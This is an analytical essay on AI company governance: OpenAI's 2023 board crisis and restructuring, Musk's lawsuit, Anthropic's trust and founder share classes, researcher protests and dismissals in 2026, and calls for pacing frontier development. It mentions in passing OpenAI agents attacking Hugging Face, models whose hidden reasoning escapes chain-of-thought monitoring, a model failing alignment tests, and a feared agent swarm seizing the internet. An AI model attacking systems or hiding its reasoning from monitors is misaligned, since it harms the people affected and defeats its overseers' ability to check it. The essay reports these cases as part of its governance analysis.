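OpenAI's reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm found that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the directors had moved too fast and had not warned important parties, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease problems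 among the managers and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended. WilmerHale had reported to Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the settlement. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence.

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said the board had learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's release in 2022, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to try to force her out. Altman replied that he disagreed with her recollection. He had earlier said he believed a board member was harming OpenAI and that he should have handled the matter with more grace. Taylor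 and Summers, writing in *The Economist*, cited the review and described the release of ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had already been available for months.

Both sides describe a loss of trust, but they disagree about whether safety was part of it. If Toner is right that the directors could not believe what Altman told them about safety checks, then "a breakdown in trust, not safety" is misleading, because a board that cannot rely on its chief executive's reports cannot supervise safety.

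Sutskever's testimony supports some of her account. In October 2025, he confirmed under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of his evidence came from Murati. He had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until the board's majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. But he testified that the process had been rushed and that the directors were inexperienced.

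### Bad structure or bad preparation

Another interpretation, based mainly on Sutskever's second point, is that the structure was adequate but the directors used it badly. They could have published specific examples, told Microsoft their reasons in advance and secured the support of a successor. Murati had supplied some of the complaints the board relied on, yet within two days she was working for Altman's return, and no charter could have prevented the mistakes that lost the board her support.

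Toner said the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them once he heard of it. They also had a reason to hurry, because if he was also trying to remove her, they risked losing their majority by waiting. This partly resembles a commitment problem, in which the side that expects to lose power acts first, but nobody seems to have offered the directors a guarantee that they then refused. Secrecy let them surprise Altman, but it also prevented them from winning over the people whose support they would need the next day.

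Each side's explanation serves its own interests. Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that self-governance cannot "reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", which makes their own mistakes less important. The directors who replaced them had reason to blame the handling of the dismissal rather than Altman's conduct. The case of Uber helps somewhat in judging between these explanations. Travis Kalanick resigned as its chief executive in 2017 because major investors demanded it, although he and his allies held much of the voting power. Founders can therefore be removed when investors support it. OpenAI's directors had the support of neither investors nor staff. Better preparation might have won over one group, and perhaps that would have been enough. But the structure gave the directors no way to survive opposition from both, and a board that is meant to put the mission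 before profit will sometimes have to decide against the wishes of both.

### The safety staff leave

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at the time. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Time reported that Altman acknowledged the criticism and said the company had "a lot more to do". OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike went to Anthropic.

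The safety researchers' departures had far less effect than the staff's threat to resign in November 2023. The researchers left a few at a time, no investor backed them, and the company could keep selling its products without them. Some also risked losing money, because OpenAI's exit agreements had allowed it to cancel the vested shares of people who refused to promise not to criticise it. After this term became public, Altman apologised for it and the company dropped it. The ability to leave gives the most power to employees whose absence would quickly stop the business. OpenAI's researchers do not always side with its chief executive, though, and in 2026 some came into conflict with its executives.

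### What the non-profit kept in 2025

OpenAI's leaders still needed more money than the old structure could easily attract. Late in 2024 they proposed that the non-profit give up control of the subsidiary and hold it as a conventional investment. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that earlier proposals would have left the charity mainly with grants to distribute. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 and agreed different terms with the attorneys general that October.

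The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares but controls the business through its right to appoint and remove every director. A memorandum with California's attorney general also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee authority to halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own safety thresholds.

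The attorneys general had less formal power over OpenAI than its board had in 2023, since they could not appoint anyone or run the company. But they did not rely on investors for money, and employees could not pressure them by threatening to quit, so OpenAI had to bargain with them. The attorneys general therefore met Madison's condition of independence, which the directors had not.

It is less clear whether it holds for the foundation. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and Aprill thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made two partial exceptions to this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher appointed in September 2026, is a foundation director who attends the business's board meetings but cannot vote.

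Altman still ordinarily decides whether to release a model. Under the company's rules, according to Stokel-Walker, an internal advisory group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether those safeguards are sufficient. His decision stands unless the committee chooses to intervene.

OpenAI's need for capital could also lead it to seek changes to the agreement. A law professor told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify it. He added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

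### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves from a charity. He asked the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and award $150 billion in damages, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

Musk had interests in the dispute beyond OpenAI's mission. In early 2018 he had proposed taking control of OpenAI himself or merging it into his car company, Tesla, and in 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt to sabotage a rival and argued that nobody had made a binding promise to keep the organisation purely non-profit.

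The case ended without an answer to that argument. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so the relevant harm had to fall after August 2021 for the first and August 2022 for the second, as International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* sets out. The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. (An appeal that xAI has brought against OpenAI concerns trade secrets and is a separate case.)

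International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* notes that the ruling left OpenAI's structure in place without settling whether the company had broken its founding commitments. A founding promise is thus a weak restraint if the people entitled to enforce it are slow to notice a breach. The 2025 terms are easier to enforce because they are written down and a public official is a party to them.

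### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they had designed an unusual governance structure for their own company before Altman's dismissal. The weekend after he was dismissed, anxious investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not.

He was confident because Anthropic divides power more indirectly. It is a public benefit corporation with an ordinary board, but a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses some of the directors. The trust's five trustees have no financial interest in the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap, for its article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic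 while it was designing the trust, thought a crisis like OpenAI's was still possible.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust began with one of five board seats and was to receive a majority as time passed or the company raised more money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It reached that majority on 14 April 2026, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted by the business ethicist Ewan Kingston. Critics had meanwhile questioned whether the trust could do anything that investors disliked. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. When Anthropic filed for its share offering in June 2026, Fortune still reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

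Anthropic had added a third centre of power by the time its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares successive drafts of its prospectus, the document that a company must publish before selling shares. The first draft gave control to the trust. A later one introduced a single "Class F" share, which belongs to a company made up of the seven founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many shares the public buys. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it. If they cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as everyone else's, so the other shareholders would decide.

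Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders will have no voice in the company. This is nearly right as long as the founders agree with each other. The founders' control has no fixed end date. However, if fewer than three of them remain for 90 days in a row, it ends after a further transition of 450 days, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

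### Who could stop a release at Anthropic

La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* describes the prospectus more exactly than other press accounts, which often say that the trust fills four of the board's seven seats. The trust elects three directors, and shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can neither appoint nor remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive Dario Amodei, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors in that role, but exempts companies controlled by a single holder, and Anthropic has used the exemption, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports.

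Suppose the founders want to release a model, or continue a training run, that the trustees think is too dangerous. The trustees cannot forbid it, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirms that under the prospectus they still cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei. They would have to work through the board, which under Delaware law directs the company's business and can replace its chief executive. Stopping the project takes four board votes. The trust can be sure of three, because it can replace any of those three directors who disagrees with it. The fourth must come from the seventh director or from a director the founders chose. If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trust cannot change that vote without the committee's agreement.

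The trust's majority therefore depends on who holds one seat when the dispute begins. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, makes the same point in La Nación, saying that the trustees may be unable to remove a majority. Replacing directors also takes time, whereas a company can release a model in a day, so the trust is better suited to changing a policy over several months than to stopping a particular launch.

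Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that Anthropic leave release decisions to the board. OpenAI's board, which failed in 2023, now has clearer written power to halt a release than Anthropic's board does.

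Anthropic's employees have a formal role that OpenAI's staff lacked. They receive "Class E" shares, which carry votes only on special matters and are distributed almost entirely according to how much stock each employee has pledged to charity. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interprets this arrangement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic's charter gives formal power to roughly the coalition that defeated OpenAI's board. This should make a sudden collapse less likely, since the people who could wreck the company by leaving can get their way by voting instead. It also weakens the trust when an outside check would be most useful, which is when founders and staff agree and are wrong.

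Anthropic is less exposed than OpenAI was to a sudden loss of capital. In June 2026 it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, so no single backer could force a decision by withholding funding. But it has also agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of those contracts. If its board stopped a major release, the company would lose the revenue and still owe the money. Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, but its trustees have not yet publicly insisted on such a delay against the combined opposition of founders, staff and shareholders. OpenAI's directors were in roughly that position by the Monday after they dismissed Altman.

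## OpenAI's researchers against its executives, 2026

OpenAI's employees were almost unanimous in 2023 when they brought Sam Altman back as chief executive. In 2026 a much smaller group of OpenAI researchers opposed the company's executives over political donations, state laws and what outsiders could learn about its models. They had no formal say in these matters but won some concessions before OpenAI dismissed three of them in October.

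### Why a few researchers have bargaining power

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that pay packages for the most sought-after AI researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. When such a researcher moves to a competitor, their old employer loses their contribution and the competitor gains it. In the race model, a researcher who adds 0.05 to their team's capability therefore changes the gap between two teams by 0.1 by switching sides. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

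Frontier developers also give researchers unusual freedom to speak in public, a habit left over from their early years as research labs. Tomek Korbak, one of the three people OpenAI later dismissed, wrote in an X post quoted by thezvi that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and happy to be free to say so. Recruits, legislators and reporters read such posts, so executives cannot contain a dispute by ignoring it.

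Safety researchers did much of the public objecting in 2026, but OpenAI had shown in 2024 that it could lose safety researchers and keep selling its products. Their objections count for more if the people who build the models share them. Jasmine Wang, another of the three, put the number of signatures on a summer letter asking for slower AI development at 1,386, and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of the staff of all frontier developers. That would be far below the near-unanimity of 2023.

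### The second $25 million

The most public argument was about Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund with money that was not OpenAI's. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as they do not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Fortune (2025) reported at the network's launch that it had $100 million to support candidates of either party who were friendly to the AI industry, and to oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. Its founders copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*.

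Brockman and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million and pledged another $25 million for 2026. They also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. By February, some OpenAI employees were uncomfortable with the scale of this giving, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and its two founders together gave Leading the Future $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

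Supporters of stricter AI rules also had political committees, some of them funded by AI companies or their employees. Anthropic gave at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal pre-emption of state AI laws. Seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a smaller committee formed partly to counter Leading the Future. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of this, according to Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026). Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, compared with $75.8 million for Leading the Future's main committee.

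The two sides had already opposed each other in a congressional primary. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote his state's law on frontier AI. Groups in favour of safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him, but he narrowly lost. The effect of the money is hard to judge from the result, since the side that spent less won. But any legislator considering an AI bill could see that sponsoring it might bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising.

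OpenAI employees complained to the company that the public thought it ran Leading the Future. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs, to explain the connection. On 1 June, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff a policy post before the company published it, according to Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that the company has given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman's donation was personal, and that OpenAI does not direct Leading the Future and cannot see into its operations. It adds, in bold, that no outside political group speaks for OpenAI.

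The post reassured some researchers, who now had something to show congressional staff. But it left out a good deal. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* points out that Lehane had advised on setting up the network. The head of its advertising arm, Build American AI, had also told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders, and later that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that the company had provided any money. The head of Build American AI may have been confusing Brockman with OpenAI, as the employees had complained people did.

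Brockman's position in the company made the separation hard to believe. He and the chief information security officer made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. According to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*, he also told the chief revenue officer in August that her time there was ending.

At the end of September he dropped plans to give the second $25 million. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that he did so because the committee had become a "distraction" at OpenAI. He may have meant the objections from staff. Emarat Al Youm's *Fearing an Exodus of Talent to Anthropic* (2026), relaying Semafor's reporting, describes leaked internal chat messages in which engineers and researchers warned that the donations were hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive staff to Anthropic.

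Nobody at OpenAI had the right to tell Brockman how to spend his own money, so the employees succeeded through persuasion and an implied threat to leave. But their pressure may not have been the only reason he stopped funding Leading the Future. They had been unhappy since at least February, and he held to his pledge for more than seven months. In that time OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and on 29 September Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary safety agreement with Trump on the company's behalf. Having just promised independent audits, he had his own reasons to stop paying for a campaign against regulation. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million, and in October it was spending in at least 48 congressional races.

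### How OpenAI's position on state bills moved

In 2025 OpenAI and other companies lobbied against California's transparency law for frontier developers, according to a news report that techyes reproduces. In spring 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks of hearing that its employees were disappointed, it withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. It also began to present SB 315 and the California and New York laws as models for federal legislation. Later it backed a California bill on independent audits at the last moment.

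Researchers told Curi that they had helped to cause this change. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that there was a lot of internal debate, but said the company's positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology and how quickly capabilities were advancing. People close to AI companies gave Curi another explanation, that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and preferred to shape it.

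The timing of the Illinois reversal favours the researchers' account. The reversal came soon after their complaints and before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot explain it. OpenAI may have seen worrying results in its own tests that spring, but outsiders cannot check this, and the company's explanation would be consistent with a reversal at almost any time.

The behaviour of Leading the Future suggests that staff pressure was not the only reason OpenAI changed its position. Soon after OpenAI endorsed SB 315, Build American AI endorsed it too, and Leading the Future supported the New York law whose co-author it had spent millions to defeat. No researcher could threaten to resign from either group. Either the political climate was changing for everyone or OpenAI had more influence over the network than it admitted. Another organisation backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both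 bills, which is some evidence against the first explanation. Most likely, OpenAI already had other reasons to change its position, and employees determined how soon it did so and perhaps how far it went.

They had less success when a request would have delayed a product. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes emails in which two employees warned top executives, months before the attack, that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as fast as possible to meet the release date, and the employees say that no new precautions followed. Executives give up little in the short term by endorsing a state bill, but postponing a release means losing revenue and perhaps a lead over competitors.

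### Three dismissals

The October dismissals grew out of an argument about secrecy. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs that a model is planning something it should not. New designs can do more of the reasoning internally, leaving less text to read. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in early September that the reasoning of the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Researchers Dismissed by OpenAI Denounce the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

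If the opaque designs perform better, a company that renounces them by itself may fall behind. The remedy is for several companies to renounce them together, and Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was working on such a commitment. The work required him to talk to outsiders about the subject OpenAI most wanted to keep secret.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries The Wall Street Journal's investigation, gives the fullest account of what followed. During the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid opaque designs. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed his group's proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and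 that he then sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. METR had brought in Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's own system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

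On 1 September the technology news site The Information published details of Astra's design, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, on 1 October according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

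OpenAI says it dismissed them for violating clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. All three say they never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling.

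The researchers say they were given reasons that only partly overlapped. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages. Korbak says OpenAI also told him it objected to how he communicated with METR. Wang says it accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had the access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it nearly a year earlier, and in September opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. A spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes an X post in which Balesni said he believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

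Korbak acknowledges that he used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, and OpenAI had assigned him to work with METR. OpenAI says that it had not approved the app, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Nobody disputes that the company was looking for a real leak. It had reason to worry about its secrets because police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms. Disappearing messages also leave an investigator unable to confirm an innocent explanation, although Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

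The public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI punished dissent. It would help to know whether other employees kept their jobs after using Signal with outside researchers, and what the written rules said at the time. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni said part of him wished the episode had been only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

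On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. A research leader told staff that he "strongly agreed" with these recommendations. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR. Later that month the company said it had run a pilot in which staff from METR and Redwood worked inside OpenAI, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. OpenAI had still not published details of the alleged misconduct.

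### Two resignations

Two other researchers left by choice. Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of playing with people's lives. He told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him. Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns.

Coxon's case shows a limit to the bargaining power researchers get from rival job offers. A researcher who thinks that OpenAI is careless and Anthropic is careful can threaten to move. But a researcher who takes the structural view of risk, and thinks that competition makes both companies careless, gains nothing by moving and can only stay and argue or leave and speak out.

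David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the beginning of October, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 frontier models and helped to draft the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release. According to Voice of Sikkim's summary, *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he then argued in an essay in The Atlantic that releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as the models improve. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slower planning and several layers of protection.

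Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture, particularly the company's confidence that it could solve problems as they arose. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes him as saying that the remedy lies deeper than "specific rules or new laws", though he also thought stronger incentives would have to come from outside the companies. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. In the last days of September, for example, it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in internal alignment tests. Safety staff could therefore still affect a launch through their ordinary work, at least when the results were bad enough.

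### A harder company to bargain with

Some officials saw the researchers' influence as a nuisance. They complained to Curi that AI companies sometimes opposed regulation and sometimes supported it. One source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer took the lead on policy. A White House official, by contrast, called OpenAI an incredible partner and pointed to the agreement it had just signed.

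In Putnam's terms, the researchers had become a domestic constituency whose consent an executive might need for a deal with a government or a competitor. A negotiator on the other side can't easily tell what the researchers will accept, because they hold no vote and publish no common position. The Illinois reversal shows the risk, since anyone who had counted on OpenAI's support for the liability bill lost it within weeks. But pressure from researchers could also make OpenAI's newer positions last longer. Legislators know that an executive who wanted to go back to opposing safety laws would now expect a fight with staff.

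The complaint also depends on who is making it. The administration preferred voluntary commitments, so a company that began to support binding state laws would look unreliable to it even if the company had changed its mind only once. Officials would also have received mixed messages from OpenAI's executives even if every researcher had kept quiet. In June OpenAI proposed that a civilian agency evaluate frontier models, while Altman praised an executive order that gave the job to the National Security Agency (Farrell 2026, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*). Brockman was paying for campaigns against the kind of law that OpenAI had begun to endorse.

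### Whistleblower protection and outside auditors

Employees of AI companies had asked for legal protection before. In 2024, 13 current and former staff signed a letter arguing that confidentiality agreements barred them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* quotes them as saying that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

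Whistleblower laws usually protect only certain kinds of report to certain recipients. A law that covered only reports to a government agency would have done little for Korbak, whose contacts were with a nonprofit and a researcher working for it. To cover those contacts, the law would have to name auditors as recipients too. It could still have helped by giving the three a tribunal that could examine OpenAI's evidence in private. The company could then have tried to prove its case without publishing its secrets. Such a law would not have applied to the argument about Brockman's donation, where employees wanted a different decision and had no hidden danger to report.

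Outside auditors reduce the need for whistleblowers, because they can look for problems without waiting for an employee to take a risk. But companies and their staff can disagree about what employees may tell auditors, and this was part of the dispute at OpenAI. Wang worries that employees will now be too afraid to tell auditors what is happening. Korbak wants companies to write down how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has partly done this by telling its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories. One of those exceptions is the architecture of its models, which largely determines whether anyone can read their reasoning. Clear rules might therefore have kept Korbak out of trouble but still prevented auditors from examining the danger that most concerned him and Balesni.

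Auditors and employees also need to report to someone who can act on what they say. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the obvious candidate because it can halt a release. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked when the committee had learned of the summer's breaches, what part it had played in the work with independent auditors, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations.

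## AI companies' attempts to agree on a slower pace

Employees and auditors can press a company to take more care, but if the company slows down as a result, a less careful rival may overtake it, and the danger may be no smaller. During 2026, several frontier developers looked for a way to slow down together. By early December they had signed a document about safety checks but had not agreed on any limit to how fast they work.

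### Two companies out of one

Anthropic grew out of a dispute inside OpenAI. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. Around the end of 2020, he and several colleagues left after disagreements over safety and the company's direction. Their departure ended the argument inside OpenAI but created a competitor whose founders knew OpenAI's methods.

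The competition soon affected what each company released. By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, but held it back partly because it did not want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and press accounts soon afterwards suggested that its executives had worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. Claude came out in March 2023, on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-4. Helen Toner's paper, which Altman disliked, praised Anthropic's delay and criticised the release of ChatGPT. The delay did not prevent a race, and Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, opens with the judgement that the generative AI boom might have come later without this rivalry. That is plausible, though Google was building similar systems and would probably have released one eventually.

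Competition did not prevent every delay. In February 2025 safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly ready for release, might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the staff to take the time they needed, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. After almost a week of tests they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei described the decision as painful. But the delay lasted only days and the results were reassuring, so it tested Anthropic's willingness to wait less than a model that failed and took six months to fix would have.

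### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023, assigned models to safety levels according to the harm they could do. A model at the third level, for instance, could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge to make a biological weapon. Anthropic had to protect such a model better against theft and block dangerous answers. If it could not do this at once, it had to weaken the model deliberately or postpone the release. Anthropic also promised that, whatever anyone else did, it would pause training of more powerful models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

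Under a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It replaced the old limit with commitments to publish reports on the risks of its models and plans for its safety work. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Transformer's article on the change was titled *The end of voluntary pauses*.

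Kaplan's argument has some force. If Anthropic stopped for six months and nobody else did, the next frontier models would all come from companies that had not stopped, and Anthropic would have less money and influence to improve those companies' habits. But the old promise mattered most in a close race, when Anthropic stood to lose a lot by keeping it, and the new policy drops the promise in exactly that case. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. The race model predicts that a company's restraint will depend on its lead, and Anthropic had now written that dependence into its policy. The reversal was lawful because Anthropic had made the rule and nobody else had the right to keep it in force.

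### Calls for joint restraint

Four months later, Anthropic's research institute published an essay arguing that AI might soon be able to design its own successors, and that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. Anthropic expected to slow its own development if other developers near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines this condition in detail.

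In late July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (apparently the letter whose signatures Jasmine Wang counted). Its central sentence, which Reece (2026) quotes, states cautiously that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. The employees were asking for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown, which probably made the letter easier to sign. Criminal Law Library Blog's *Pacing the Frontier* interpreted the letter as an appeal for governance to keep up with the technology rather than an argument against advancing AI.

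In July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made a more specific proposal, which saanyaojha describes in *Please Look Up*. He called for a US-led international system of oversight in which developers would submit frontier models for testing before releasing them. The industry would fund the testing body but not govern it. Hassabis partly modelled the body on FINRA, the private regulator of American securities firms.

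Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that progress had sped up greatly since the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought that models were capable enough for this research, and that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk.

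Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit outside evaluators and give them access similar to its own staff's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted the US government to exempt the companies' talks from antitrust law, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). He also suggested an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. He thought such a limit was only just possible. Infobae noted that Anthropic had committed itself only to admitting the evaluators, so any slowdown depended on what other companies and governments did.

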